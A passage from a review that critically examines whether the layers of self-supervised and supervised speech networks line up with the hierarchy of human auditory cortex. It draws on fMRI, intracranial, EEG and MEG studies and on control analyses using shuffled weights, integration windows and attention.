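This is the strongest published support for the claim that cortical order follows layer order, because it doesn't rely on centring. But the scores are very small in the most interesting parts of the map. They reach 74% of the noise ceiling in Heschl's gyrus but average only 19% across the cortex. The network accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in the response in the inferior frontal gyrus, and about 0.02% in the motor areas, where the raw score is 0.013. The differences between layers in these areas must be even smaller.

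With 412 people, a tiny average difference between layers can be real, but the significance test behind the map doesn't show whether it is. Millet and colleagues coloured only voxels that passed a very strict threshold ($p < 10^{-18}$). Passing it means that the network predicts the voxel better than chance, not that its best layer beats the other 18. According to the caption, the map shows the layer with the highest average score over listeners, but according to the methods section, it shows a circular average of each listener's best layer.

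Millet and colleagues warn that pooling so many people could hide a more modular organisation in individual brains. A gradual change in the group map could come from averaging people whose areas have sharp borders in slightly different places.

Some results also cast doubt on whether these networks are good models of auditory cortex. In the comparison of 19 networks, wav2vec 2.0 predicted responses to everyday sounds worse than any of the main networks that Tuckute and colleagues trained themselves, and they raise this point about Millet's results. However, they tested a version that had been further trained to recognise speech, so the criticism applies only loosely to the self-supervised one. *Signatures of the Auditory Cortex Reveal Discrepancies Across Speech Recognition Models* describes a different test that simulates fMRI experiments on the networks and checks for response patterns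 typical of auditory cortex. Models trained on units smaller than words, such as phonemes, reproduced these patterns best, and self-supervised and word-level models did worse.

### One best layer for every area

In some studies, the same layer best matches fMRI responses in every area. *Training neural networks to recognize speech increased their correspondence* (Thompson, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) compared convolutional networks with high-field (7-Tesla) fMRI responses to speech in cortical and subcortical auditory regions. Training the networks to recognise triphones made them more similar to the brain.

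But it didn't produce a shared hierarchy, because all the auditory regions were most similar to the same layer, the first fully connected one. That layer lies between general-purpose intermediate layers and final layers specialised for the task. Thompson and colleagues suggest that a finer correspondence may require different architectures or training goals.

This is a direct counterexample to Kell's result, since both groups used supervised convolutional networks. Their stimuli differed, and a set of varied everyday sounds may separate primary from non-primary cortex more clearly than speech alone. That can't be the whole explanation, because Vaidya and Millet found their gradients using only speech.

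The difference between absolute and relative preference may be another part of the explanation. Vaidya and colleagues found that layer 9 was the best layer for both auditory cortex and the whole cortex. If they had reported only that, their result would have looked similar to Thompson's. Thompson's data might also contain a gradient in relative preference that doesn't affect which layer scored highest.

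More recent fMRI studies of speech models have replicated the average curve across layers more clearly than the map of which regions prefer which layers. *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025) reports that the upper-middle layers of ordinary wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT best predict late language regions, a pattern similar to the one Vaidya and colleagues found in auditory cortex.

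Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, offer a possible reason why the same layers predict so many cortical areas well. They used fMRI recordings of three people who each listened to about 20 hours of stories, and they estimated the intrinsic dimension of every layer, roughly the number of independent ways its output varies. In the large versions of WavLM and Whisper, layers with a higher intrinsic dimension predicted the fMRI responses better, with rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.97. The relationship was not significant in the smaller WavLM (−0.14).

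Cheng and colleagues averaged these scores over the brain, so they don't show whether areas differ. But if a richer layer gives the regression more useful information everywhere, the richest layer should tend to score highest in every area, regardless of its function. Differences between areas would then appear mainly after subtracting each layer's average, as they did in the map by Vaidya and colleagues. The failure in the smaller WavLM is a reason for caution, since that model is about the same size as the HuBERT they used.

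### Two steps or a full sequence

The fMRI maps support a difference in preferred layers between primary auditory cortex and the cortex beyond it. They give much weaker support to a sequence of acoustic, phonetic and lexical areas that each prefer different layers. Such a sequence would require intermediate areas, presumably on the STG, that reliably match deeper layers than Heschl's gyrus does and shallower layers than the angular gyrus does.

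*Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* describes recordings from small groups of neurons. Sites outside primary cortex matched deeper network layers more often than primary sites did, but the best layer varied so much within each region that many non-primary sites resembled primary ones, and vice versa.

Vaidya's principal components help show whether voxels that prefer middle layers are really missing. If there were three equally large groups of voxels, one predicted only by early layers, one only by middle layers and one only by late layers, two components would each capture half the variation after centring, because a single contrast between early and late layers can't describe a group that peaks in between. If the groups instead differed only in how strongly they favoured late layers over early ones, with the middle group favouring neither, one component would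 capture all the variation.

The real data have one dominant component, so they look more like the second case. There could still be a middle stage. If neighbouring layers have similar scores, the second component shrinks even when the areas peak at different depths. A phonetic stage confined to a small part of the STG would also have little effect on an analysis of the whole cortex. But the component that Vaidya and colleagues mapped contrasts early layers with late ones, so it can't by itself show three stages.

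The map by Millet and colleagues could in principle show more, since it assigns each voxel its own layer, but it is hard to know what those layers contain. Millet and colleagues ran probes on their own networks and listed the layer from which they could most easily recover each kind of information, averaged over ten splits of the data. In the table, layers 1 to 7 are convolutional and layers 8 to 19 are transformer layers.

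| Training language | Spectrogram | Phonemes | Word vectors | Parts of speech | Sentence vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.0 | 15.2 | 14.0 | 14.4 | 14.0 |
| French | 8.0 | 11.0 | 12.7 | 11.8 | 13.0 |
| Mandarin | 9.1 | 11.9 | 12.2 | 11.9 | 13.0 |

The layers of the English network separate sound from language but barely separate the levels of language. The spectrogram peaks at the first transformer layer, and all the other features peak six or seven layers later, within about one layer of each other, with phonemes last. Knowing that a voxel's best layer is 14 or 15 therefore doesn't tell us whether the voxel follows phonemes, words or whole sentences.

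The French and Mandarin networks look closer to the textbook order, with phonemes one or two layers before sentences. But all the test sentences were in English, which neither network was trained on. The table therefore doesn't show what order they follow for French or Mandarin speech, which is what the French and Mandarin listeners heard.

Areas beyond primary cortex may also differ in specialisation rather than in their position in a processing hierarchy. In Kell's network, the speech branch best predicted speech-selective voxels, and the music branch best predicted music-selective ones. Tuckute and colleagues trained the same architectures on the same recordings with different labels. Networks trained to identify words or speakers generally predicted speech-selective responses best, while those trained to label everyday sounds and music best predicted responses selective for pitch or music.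 If non-primary cortex is divided in this way, several areas could match the same depth in different networks, and layer depth would not capture most of the differences between them.

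## Layer preferences in electrical recordings of the brain

Electrodes record brain activity fast enough to track individual phonemes, so they might reveal a middle stage of processing that fMRI blurs together with the stages before and after it. They also show when each site responds. If layer depth corresponds to processing stage in the brain, sites that match deeper layers should usually respond later.

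### From the auditory nerve to the superior temporal gyrus

Li and colleagues played their nine English-speaking patients up to 25 minutes of unconnected sentences from 402 speakers. (The number of sentences is 599 in some parts of their paper and 499 in others.) Of the 553 electrodes over auditory cortex, they analysed the 197 that responded clearly to speech: 53 over Heschl's gyrus and 144 over the superior temporal gyrus (STG).

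For each site, they first fitted a model with 208 hand-built features, which described the spectrogram, loudness, pitch and phonetic features of the speech. They then divided the variance that a HuBERT layer explained by the variance that these features explained:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{R^2_{\text{layer}}}{R^2_{\text{hand-built}}}$$

A layer that does as well as the hand-built features scores 1. Dividing the layer's result by that of the hand-built features makes noisy and clean sites comparable, because noise lowers both. But at sites where the hand-built features already do very well, a network can't score much above 1.

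| Area | Sites | Best layer | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory nerve (simulated) | 50 | Transformer 1 | 1.40 |
| Midbrain (simulated) | 100 | Transformer 1 | 1.76 |
| Heschl's gyrus | 53 | Transformer 1 | 1.03 |
| STG | 144 | Transformer 10 | 1.23 |

HuBERT's convolutional layers and first four transformer layers predicted the simulated nerve and midbrain best. Within the convolutional stack, earlier layers did better for the nerve and later ones for the midbrain. The layers therefore follow the order of the two stages, but that order is built into the simulation, whose midbrain neurons take their input from its nerve fibres. The result shows that HuBERT's early layers compute something close to standard models of hearing below the cortex.

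Li and colleagues did record the STG, and later layers predicted its activity better than earlier ones. This may be because deep layers have access to more of the surrounding sound. To allow for this, Li and colleagues let the regression use up to 400 milliseconds of each layer's past output and chose the best length for each layer. Even with a longer window, the convolutional layers predicted the STG less well than the deeper transformer layers. The test can't exclude an effect of context beyond 400 milliseconds, since a transformer layer draws on the whole sentence, including sounds that the patient hasn't heard yet.

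Li and colleagues also used regressions on the spectrogram to estimate how long each area keeps responding to a sound. Responses in the simulated nerve and midbrain were mostly over within 100 milliseconds. In Heschl's gyrus they lasted about 200 milliseconds on average, and at some STG sites they lasted 300 milliseconds or more. Heschl's gyrus therefore sits between the midbrain and the STG by this measure, as in the classical account, but not when the areas are ordered by their preferred HuBERT layers.

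### The exception at Heschl's gyrus

All 12 transformer layers predicted responses in Heschl's gyrus about equally well, and none did significantly better than the hand-built features (layer 1 had a 3% advantage, p = 0.23). The best results from the other types of network and layer that Li and colleagues tried explained between 3.5% less and 11.4% more variance than the hand-built features.

They conclude that speech networks don't model Heschl's gyrus well. This conclusion is easy to misread because a normalised score near 1 means the network does as well as 208 features chosen by experts. In the fMRI study by Millet and colleagues, Heschl's gyrus had the highest prediction scores of any area, and an untrained network did almost as well there as the trained one. Both results make sense if responses in Heschl's gyrus mostly follow the acoustics, which leaves little for a trained network to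 add.

The flat curve is a bigger problem for the claimed correspondence. If Heschl's gyrus is an early stage of speech processing, early layers should predict its activity better than late layers do. The fMRI studies found some sign of this, at least relative to other areas, but Li and colleagues found none.

The test may have been too weak to detect a small difference. The sites over Heschl's gyrus came from four patients and numbered about a third of those over the STG. The gyrus also includes some non-primary cortex, which might match other layers better.

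Another possibility is that the deep layers retain the information that Heschl's gyrus responds to. Hamilton and colleagues found that Heschl's gyrus encodes spectrotemporal detail and the absolute pitch of the voice. In HuBERT, loudness and pitch can be recovered from every layer, though absolute pitch becomes somewhat harder to recover in deeper layers. A regression could therefore predict responses in Heschl's gyrus about equally well from layer 1 and layer 12, even if layer 12 mainly represents something else.

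Li and colleagues connect the exception to the parallel pathways described earlier, in which the STG receives some input directly from the thalamus. Their data fit that account but don't favour it over a chain, because acoustic information that survives in every layer would produce a flat curve either way.

### Onset and sustained sites

The STG has at least two kinds of response, which are lumped together when a single best layer is given for the whole gyrus. Li and colleagues sorted the 144 STG sites by the average shape of their response to a sentence. Activity continued through the sentence at 83 sites and was more transient at the other 61, with a burst at the start.

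The sustained sites matched layer 10 best, with a normalised score of 1.26. Layers 6 to 12 didn't differ significantly, so the result supports a preference for the later half of the network rather than for layer 10 in particular. The onset sites matched layer 5 best, with a score of 1.20, but among the other transformer layers, only the first was significantly worse.

The onset sites didn't clearly match any layer, though they should have matched the shallowest ones if they form a fast pathway that does little processing. Li and colleagues suggest that every layer of HuBERT carries information about the start of a sentence, along with whatever else that layer adds. If so, onset sites, much like sites in Heschl's gyrus, would be useless for testing the order of layers.

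The tests treat each electrode, rather than each patient, as an independent case. Li and colleagues report that the results were largely consistent across patients, but nine people are too few to estimate how much the pattern varies in the population.

### A recogniser that hears speech in order

The clearest layer map from electrode recordings comes from *Parallel hierarchical encoding of linguistic representations in the human auditory cortex*, in which Keshishian, Mischler and colleagues used a supervised speech recogniser trained to transcribe speech letter by letter. Because it learned from transcripts, its layers can't show what a network learns from sound alone. Its advantage over HuBERT is that it is causal, meaning that its output at any moment depends only on the audio up to that point.

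The network has six recurrent layers that process the spectrogram. A seventh, on a separate branch, works like a small language model, using the letters already written to help predict the next one. Keshishian and colleagues treat it as the deepest layer, although it doesn't follow the sixth in processing the sound.

Fifteen epilepsy patients listened to 30 minutes of stories and repeated the last sentence whenever the recording paused. All had electrodes reaching into the brain, which cover Heschl's gyrus much better than a surface sheet does, and three also had electrodes on the brain's surface. Of 291 sites that responded to speech, 94 were in Heschl's gyrus, including 28 in its inner, rear part, the primary auditory area. Another 42 were in the inferior frontal gyrus, which Li and colleagues hadn't analysed.

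Keshishian and colleagues found the layer with the highest prediction score for each site. Early layers were relatively often the best match in primary auditory cortex. Deeper layers became more common in the planum temporale and middle STG, then in the posterior and anterior STG and the inferior frontal gyrus. A site's best layer correlated with its distance from primary auditory cortex (rank correlation 0.613). These results come from the February 2025 preprint. *Human brain and AI speech recognition decode speech in similar step-by-step stages* (Fadelli, 2026) reports that the study has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

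This is better evidence for a sequence than most of the fMRI maps provide, because it includes several areas between the primary cortex and the frontal lobe. But the map shows only which layer matches best at each site, not how much better it matches than the others. The summary by area also shows only in which area a given layer is most often the best match, so an area can stand out for a layer that matches best at only a minority of its sites.

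Longer memory in deeper layers could explain part of the correlation with distance. Each regression used the layer's output at a single delay, whereas Li and colleagues' regressions could combine up to 400 milliseconds of it. A single-delay regression can predict a site that responds to the last 300 milliseconds of sound only if the layer's output at that delay retains information about that whole period. Integration windows are known to lengthen with distance from primary cortex, so if deeper recurrent layers retain information for longer, more distant sites will match deeper layers regardless of what else those layers encode.

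Keshishian and colleagues argue against a related explanation, that deep layers look linguistic only because they process longer stretches of speech. A network trained on French encoded the higher-level features of English speech much more weakly than one trained on English. This test compared what the layers contain, but the researchers didn't use the French network to predict brain responses, so it doesn't show why particular sites match particular layers.

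The choice of network may also explain why Heschl's gyrus matched early layers here but no particular layer of HuBERT. A recogniser doesn't need the pitch of a voice to transcribe words, and this one encoded pitch strongly only in its early layers. HuBERT encodes pitch through to its last layer. A site that follows pitch would therefore match the recogniser's early layers best but match all of HuBERT's layers about equally well, even with no difference in the brain.

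The deeper matches were mostly in the left hemisphere. Uneven coverage accounts for some of this: 42% of the responsive sites on the right were in Heschl's gyrus, compared with 26% on the left, and the right anterior STG had none. But the difference was also significant within the planum temporale, the middle and posterior STG and the inferior frontal gyrus, though it was absent in Heschl's gyrus. The recogniser has no hemispheres, so its layers have no equivalent of this division. Li and colleagues couldn't have detected a difference between hemispheres, because all their electrodes were on the left.

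### Whisper in conversations and stories

Goldstein, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A unified acoustic-to-speech-to-language embedding space*, recorded four epilepsy patients around the clock as they talked with family, friends and hospital staff, whereas in most experiments people lie still and listen to recordings. The data, from 644 usable electrodes in the left hemisphere, cover about 50 hours of listening and 50 hours of speaking, or some 520,000 words.

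The researchers compared three stages of a small version of Whisper: the input to its encoder, the encoder's top layer, and a late layer of its decoder. While the patients listened, the encoder input significantly predicted activity at 46 electrodes, the top encoder layer at 186, and the decoder layer at 135. The top encoder layer predicted activity better than the decoder layer in the superior temporal gyrus and sensorimotor cortex, while the decoder layer was better in the inferior frontal gyrus and angular gyrus.

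The result fits a hierarchy, but it doesn't test layer order within a speech network, because it leaves out the layers between the encoder's input and its top. In the main comparison, the researchers also gave the decoder a written transcript instead of audio, so the encoder-decoder contrast is between features computed from sound and features computed from text. Surface electrodes also miss Heschl's gyrus, the earliest cortical stage.

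The division between areas was also far from sharp. Both the encoder and the decoder significantly predicted activity in all the main areas. When Goldstein and colleagues reconnected the decoder to the audio, its predictions improved, even in the inferior frontal gyrus, which preferred the text-based features.

Ciferri, Boccato and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding*, compared the six encoder layers of a version of Whisper, using recordings of nine patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast. Layer 4 had the highest average score, significantly higher than that of every other layer except layer 5.

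For this comparison, Ciferri and colleagues trained a small recurrent network with an attention step, rather than an ordinary regression, to predict brain responses from each layer's output. The network predicted the recordings better than a linear model did, but it can also do further processing of its own, which makes the layer comparison harder to interpret. It might compute from layer 2 some of what Whisper computes in layers 3 and 4, which would hide real differences between the layers. The researchers ran their linear models only on layer 4, so it isn't known whether a linear comparison would pick the same layer.

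### Recordings from outside the head

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp. Like ECoG, it tracks brain activity millisecond by millisecond, but each electrode picks up a mixture of signals from many areas, so EEG can't show which area prefers which layer. Because volunteers are easy to recruit and don't need surgery, researchers can use EEG to test whether the preference depends on what the listener is doing.

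*Deep-learning models reveal how context and listener attention shape electrophysiological correlates* (Anderson, Davis and Lalor, 2024) first examines EEG recordings from 19 people who listened to about an hour of *The Old Man and the Sea*. Deeper layers of Whisper's encoder predicted the EEG better (the average rank correlation between depth and prediction score was 0.77), and the last of the six layers predicted it best at every electrode. Adding that layer to measures of the loudness envelope raised the average prediction score from 0.041 to 0.056.

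They then analyzed recordings of 27 people who had heard two audiobooks at once, one in each ear, and followed only one of them. Prediction again improved with depth for the story people followed (0.78), but got slightly worse with depth for the story they ignored (−0.26). For the ignored story, no layer improved prediction beyond what the loudness envelope achieved alone.

Both stories reached the listener's ears, and the network processed both in the same way, so the advantage of the deep layers must depend on something the brain does with attended speech. This is hard to explain if deep layers predict brain activity only because they describe the sound better. Weaker responses to the ignored story could have flattened the relationship with depth, but they wouldn't reverse it.

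Anderson and colleagues also found that adding a layer of the text model GPT-2 improved EEG predictions from Whisper's input and first four layers but not from its last two, which suggests that those two already contain the information from GPT-2 that helps predict the EEG. Scrambling the order of the last layer's frames within each word made the predictions worse for most listeners, so that layer also predicts the EEG through detail finer than whole words.

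Ciferri and colleagues used the same version of Whisper as Anderson and colleagues, but found that layer 4 did best, not layer 6. Anderson and colleagues gave the network up to 30 seconds of preceding speech, while Ciferri and colleagues gave it clips of 2.2 seconds. The two studies also predicted the responses in different ways, and scalp recordings mix signals that electrodes on the brain pick up separately. Any of these differences could move the peak by two layers, so the best layer in one study is a poor guide to the best layer in a different set-up.

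Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Hear Like Us?*, compared EEG from two groups of listeners with 12 newer models, audio language models that attach a speech encoder to a large language model. The layers they examined belong to the language model, so they all come after the speech encoder, which processes the sound. They used eight measures of similarity, and the layer that best matched the EEG depended on the measure.

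The ranking of the models also depended on the measure. In recordings of people listening to *Alice in Wonderland*, one version of the Ultravox model scored lowest of all 12 models on a rank-based form of representational similarity analysis and highest on a measure of general statistical dependence. Since the choice of measure can change the results this much, a difference of a few layers doesn't support strong conclusions.

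Similarity on the rank-based measure was weakest in the first 250 milliseconds and strongest between 250 and 500. Yang, Xiao and colleagues link the peak to the N400, a brain response associated with word meaning that appears about 400 milliseconds after a word. But they divided the recordings by sentence, and many words begin later in the sentence.

The scores may also be inflated. Brain activity and a model's output both change gradually, so moments close together in a sentence resemble each other in both. That alone produces some similarity between the two. The significance test compared the real data with versions in which the moments were shuffled. Shuffling removes the gradual change as well as any genuine match, so a significant result could reflect either one.

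Magnetoencephalography (MEG) has been used less. *On the similarities of representations in artificial and brain neural networks* (2022), an MEG study of a supervised speech recogniser, found a roughly hierarchical organisation in auditory cortex that qualitatively matched the recogniser's hidden layers. The researchers also used patterns of brain activity to reorganise the recogniser's layers, after which it identified words more accurately.

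### The order of layers and the order of responses

Each layer of HuBERT or Whisper's encoder processes the whole clip at once, so it has no response time. Researchers can only test whether recording sites that respond later match deeper layers. With a causal network, they can also compare response times, because a layer that needs more of a word to identify it can do so only after that sound arrives.

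In the recordings by Keshishian and colleagues, the depth of a site's best layer in this network was more closely related to the site's distance from primary cortex than to its response delay. Distance accounts for 38% of the variation in rank. The rank correlation with delay was 0.373, which is reliably above zero but accounts for only about 14%. Sites further away also tend to respond later, so it isn't clear that delay would help predict the best layer once distance is known.

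They also measured when different kinds of information peaked in the brain and in the network's units. Nima Mesgarani, the study's senior author, told Fadelli that both follow "a nearly identical sequence", from acoustic features to speech sounds, words and meaning. Some of this agreement comes from the order in which speech provides information. A listener can identify the /b/ of "boat" almost at once but needs to hear more to know that the word isn't "bone". Any system that recognises words as they arrive will show roughly this order, however it works.

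Anderson and colleagues compared timing across models rather than layers. The loudness envelope best predicted EEG activity 31 milliseconds later, Whisper's last layer 63 milliseconds later and GPT-2 125 milliseconds later. A measure of each word's unexpectedness did best at 406 milliseconds. This is the expected order, but the analysis used 31-millisecond steps, so the envelope and Whisper are only one step apart. Whisper's predictions also stayed fairly good for about 400 milliseconds, which suggests that a single layer contains information relevant to several stages of the response.

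Ciferri and colleagues did compare layers over time. Lower layers best matched most electrodes just before and around the start of a word, and middle layers did afterwards, as would be expected if processing progressed from sound to speech sounds. But the clips given to the model included only 200 milliseconds of sound before each word, while the brain was still responding to what the patient had heard earlier. The deeper layers may have done worse in the early windows because the clips contained so little preceding speech.

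The largest gap in timing comes from everyday conversation. Goldstein and colleagues found that while patients listened, predictions peaked on average 54 milliseconds after the start of a word in the STG and 247 milliseconds after in the inferior frontal gyrus. They used the encoder's top layer for the STG and the decoder layer for the frontal area, so the gap reflects differences in the features as well as the brain areas. Because these times are averages, they are compatible with the few fast frontal sites that Hullett and colleagues found.

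When the patients spoke, the order reversed. Predictions from the decoder layer peaked in the inferior frontal gyrus about 500 milliseconds before a word, and predictions from the encoder peaked in sensorimotor cortex about 200 milliseconds before it. The decoder still predicted activity in the inferior frontal gyrus better, and the encoder still predicted activity in sensorimotor cortex better. An area can therefore match a stage of the network because of the kind of information the area handles, even when activity doesn't reach the areas in the same order as the stages.

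## What architecture, training and context contribute to the match

Deep layers could match later cortical areas even in a network that had learned nothing about speech. In many networks, deeper units can draw on a longer stretch of sound, and so do cortical sites further from primary auditory cortex. Each layer also adds a nonlinear step that takes its output further from the waveform, and responses in later cortical areas are probably further from it too. Either similarity alone might align layers with areas. To test this, researchers have kept a network's architecture the same and either changed what it learned or left it untrained.

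### Shuffled weights

In *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, Tuckute and colleagues shuffled the learned weights within each stage of their networks. A shuffled network keeps the original's layers, connections and overall spread of weights, but loses the arrangement of weights that training produced.

Shuffling removed the difference in best layer between primary and non-primary auditory cortex. None of the six comparisons remained significant (p > 0.16 in each), and the maps of best layers were fairly uniform. The architecture alone therefore doesn't seem to produce this difference. However, the shuffled networks predicted brain responses worse than a standard set of spectrotemporal filters did, so a weak gradient would be hard to detect.

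Shuffling worsened predictions of some kinds of response much more than others. Earlier research had broken down the responses of auditory cortex to the same 165 sounds into six components. Shuffled networks were still fairly good at predicting the two components that follow sound frequency, because a convolutional network that receives a cochleagram keeps frequencies apart whatever its weights are. Their predictions worsened most for the components selective for pitch, speech and music.

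The training doesn't have to involve recognising speech. Nearly all of the 15 networks in the comparison showed the step, including two trained only to name musical genres and two trained only to label everyday sounds. Their training audio included some speech, because songs contain words and the clips for the labelling task had speech mixed in, but the networks didn't have to identify it.

Tuckute and colleagues also retrained their word and speaker networks on speech without background noise, and the networks then predicted auditory cortex worse in both groups of listeners. Predictions also worsened for the components selective for pitch and music. This fits the suggestion by Kell and colleagues that deeper layers and non-primary cortex both respond less to steady noise, but the retraining test measured overall prediction, not whether the order of layers matched the cortical hierarchy.

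### How well an untrained network predicts the brain

Millet and colleagues compared four versions of wav2vec 2.0. One had random weights, and the other three were each trained on about 600 hours of audio: sounds not made by people, speech in a language foreign to the listener, or speech in the listener's own language. The table gives each network's prediction score as a percentage of the native-language network's score, for people listening to English stories.

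| Area | Untrained | Non-speech sounds | Foreign speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heschl's gyrus | 90% | 96% | 99% |
| Superior temporal gyrus | 80% | 91% | 97% |
| Superior temporal sulcus | 70% | 87% | 94% |
| Inferior frontal gyrus | 71% | 82% | 91% |
| All cortex | 76% | 88% | 96% |

In their discussion, Millet and colleagues give 67% for the untrained network and 87% for the non-speech network in the superior temporal gyrus and sulcus, close to the table's figures for the sulcus. Averaged over voxels, training on non-speech sounds raised the correlation by 0.006, switching to foreign speech added 0.002, and switching to native speech added another 0.002. All three steps were statistically reliable with 412 listeners, though they were smaller for the listeners in the table. Self-supervised training scored 0.002 higher than training the same network to recognise phonemes, so the training method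 mattered about as much as the language.

Millet and colleagues were surprised by how well the untrained and non-speech networks did. They suggest that auditory cortex must be tuned to non-speech sounds because it receives them all the time. That could explain the non-speech network's score but not the untrained network's. The untrained network more likely does well because its random filters turn the sound into hundreds of signals, some of which still follow its loudness or show whether anyone is speaking. During a story, these signals may account for much of what a regression can predict.

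These results are compatible with the shuffled-weight test, in which training seemed essential, because an untrained network can have a high overall score without the best-fitting layer differing between areas. Suppose the first and last layers of an untrained network both score 0.19 in Heschl's gyrus and 0.04 in the superior temporal sulcus. After training, the first layer scores 0.21 and 0.05 in these areas, and the last layer scores 0.20 and 0.06. The first layer now fits better in Heschl's gyrus, and the last layer fits better in the sulcus. This layer order comes entirely from gains of 0.01 or 0.02, although the untrained network had already reached two-thirds of the best trained score in the sulcus.

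Millet and colleagues compared the four networks' overall scores but not their regional layer maps, so their results don't show whether a network trained only on non-speech sounds would produce the same map as one trained on speech. In the table, training matters least in Heschl's gyrus and more in the superior temporal sulcus and inferior frontal gyrus, as we would expect if Heschl's gyrus responds mostly to acoustic features.

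### The order of features without speech training

Where a feature peaks may say little about what a network has learned, because the order of peaks can arise without training. In the untrained network that Millet and colleagues probed, the spectrogram was easiest to recover from layer 2 of 19, while phonemes, word vectors, parts of speech and sentence vectors were all easiest to recover from around layers 8 and 9, the first two transformer layers. The first transformer layer is the earliest point at which a frame can contain information from the rest of the word or sentence.

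Training on speech, and on the right language, made phonemes, words and sentences easier to recover, but hardly changed the layers where recovery peaked. In the network trained on non-speech sounds, recovery of phonemes peaked at layer 15.7 on average, compared with 15.2 in the English network. Recovery of word vectors peaked at layer 14.0 in both.

Peak positions can also vary a lot between networks with the same architecture. The spectrogram peaked at layer 8.0 in the English and French networks but at 18.9, practically the last layer, in a Dutch one. Finding the peaks in the expected order is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the levels of speech. How well each feature can be recovered is more informative.

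### Time windows that grow with training

The shuffled-weight test was meant to rule out that deeper layers match later areas merely because they cover more time. Whether it does depends on what makes the deeper layers' time windows longer. Keshishian, Norman-Haignere and Mesgarani (2021), in *Understanding Adaptive, Multiscale Temporal Integration In Deep Speech Recognition Systems*, measured these windows in Deep Speech 2, the supervised recogniser with five recurrent layers.

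They used the method that Norman-Haignere and colleagues had used on the brain, with speech segments of 23 lengths, from 20 milliseconds to 2.48 seconds, in two random orders. For every unit in the network, they then calculated

$$\rho(t) = \mathrm{corr}_s\big(r_A(s,t),\; r_B(s,t)\big)$$

where $r_A(s,t)$ and $r_B(s,t)$ are the unit's responses at time $t$ after the start of segment $s$ in the two orders, and the correlation runs over all segments of the same length. When $\rho$ is close to 1, the neighbouring segments no longer affect the response. They defined a unit's integration window as the shortest segment length at which the peak of $\rho$ reached 0.75.

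In an untrained network, the median window stayed between 167 and 204 milliseconds across the recurrent layers. Training shortened the windows in the early layers and lengthened them in the later ones, so that they ranged from 58 milliseconds in the first convolutional layer to 592 in the last recurrent layer. A purely convolutional network and a purely recurrent one developed similar progressions.

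This weakens the shuffled-weight test. If training produces most of the growth in time windows, shuffling the weights removes that growth along with everything else the network has learned. The test then rules out the architecture as the cause of the gradient, but not learned differences in time scale. Shuffling may remove less of the growth in the convolutional networks that Tuckute and colleagues built, because the longest stretch of sound that can affect a unit grows with depth whatever the weights are. But the stretch that actually affects a unit can be much shorter.

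Khatami and Escabí (2020), in *Spiking network optimized for word recognition in noise predicts auditory system hierarchy*, also found a progression from fast to slow in a different kind of network, whose units fire in brief pulses, as neurons do. Its early levels followed changes in loudness at several hundred cycles per second, while its deep levels followed slower features such as syllables. The auditory pathway loses fast detail in a similar way. In the network, discarding this detail also removed noise, which helped it recognise words. A progression from short to long time scales may therefore be a common solution to recognising words in noise.

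### Windows that follow speech units

To find out whether the network's windows follow units of speech or a fixed amount of time, Keshishian and colleagues stretched and compressed the recordings by 20% and calculated

$$\text{adaptation} = \frac{I_{\text{new}}/I_{\text{normal}} - 1}{D_{\text{new}}/D_{\text{normal}} - 1}$$

where $I$ is the length of the window and $D$ is the duration of the speech. If speech becomes 20% longer and a 500-millisecond window grows to 600 milliseconds, the index is 1. If the window stays at 500, it is 0.

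The untrained network scored close to 0 throughout. In the trained network, the median index rose between the first and third recurrent layers, from 0.19 to 0.84 for stretched speech and from 0.21 to 0.63 for compressed speech. The later layers had therefore learned to integrate over units closer to phonemes or words than to a fixed duration.

In the experiment by Norman-Haignere and colleagues that Neuroscience News describes, human auditory cortex instead integrated speech over a fixed time scale. The late layers of Deep Speech 2 have long windows, like non-primary auditory cortex, but theirs aren't fixed. A regression on speech at normal speed can't detect this difference, so a deep layer could predict the STG well just because both integrate over several hundred milliseconds. The human experiment covered only auditory cortex, so windows in later language regions might still follow the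 length of words or phrases.

### Attention to earlier phonemes and syllables

Li and colleagues used the attention weights to examine whether training leads HuBERT's deeper transformer layers to make more use of context.

They made templates of what attention would look like if it followed the units of speech. In the template for the previous phoneme, every frame in the vowel of "boat" has a 1 for each frame of the /b/ and a 0 for all other frames. Other templates covered the current phoneme, the phoneme two back, the rest of the current syllable and the two syllables before it. For each layer $x$ and template $q$, the attention score was

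$$\text{AS}_{x,q} = \underset{h,\,n}{\text{mean}}\;\mathrm{corr}\big(W_{x,h}^{(n)},\, A_q^{(n)}\big)$$

where $W$ holds the attention weights of head $h$ for sentence $n$, and $A_q$ is the template for that sentence. (Each layer has 12 heads, which calculate separate sets of weights.)

Attention to preceding phonemes and syllables generally increased with depth in the trained HuBERT but not in a copy with random weights. Layers with more of this attention predicted responses in the superior temporal gyrus better, but predicted those in the auditory nerve, midbrain and Heschl's gyrus no better, and if anything worse.

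The correlation with STG prediction rests on only 12 layers, and any property that increases with depth, such as the length of the time window, would tend to correlate with the STG scores. The templates also don't fully separate attention to speech units from attention at a fixed time lag. If attention from a frame in the vowel simply went to whatever came 100 milliseconds earlier, it would often fall on the /b/ and match the template for the previous phoneme. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their result is a correlation and that causal tests remain to be done. One such test would block attention to earlier syllables in the deeper layers and check whether prediction of the STG gets worse.

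### English and Mandarin

Li and colleagues also compared native with foreign speech to test whether the advantage of deep layers depends on language. Patients who spoke only English and three who spoke only Mandarin listened to recordings in both languages. Li and colleagues trained a second HuBERT on 755 hours of Mandarin, and in the main comparison they paired each network with listeners who spoke its language.

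The English network predicted activity in the English speakers' STG better when they listened to English than when they listened to Mandarin. The difference in normalised score was 0.160 at the convolutional output, 0.211 at the first transformer layer and 0.314 at the tenth. The Mandarin network predicted activity in the Mandarin speakers' STG better when they listened to Mandarin, by 0.293 at the convolutional output and 0.405 at the ninth transformer layer. A model based only on the spectrogram predicted responses to the two languages about equally well in each group, so the responses to one language weren't simply easier to predict.

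Layers with more attention to preceding phonemes and syllables predicted the STG better only when people heard their native language, not when English speakers heard Mandarin or Mandarin speakers heard English. This is the study's best evidence against a pure time-scale explanation, since a layer that merely covered more time should have had an advantage in both languages.

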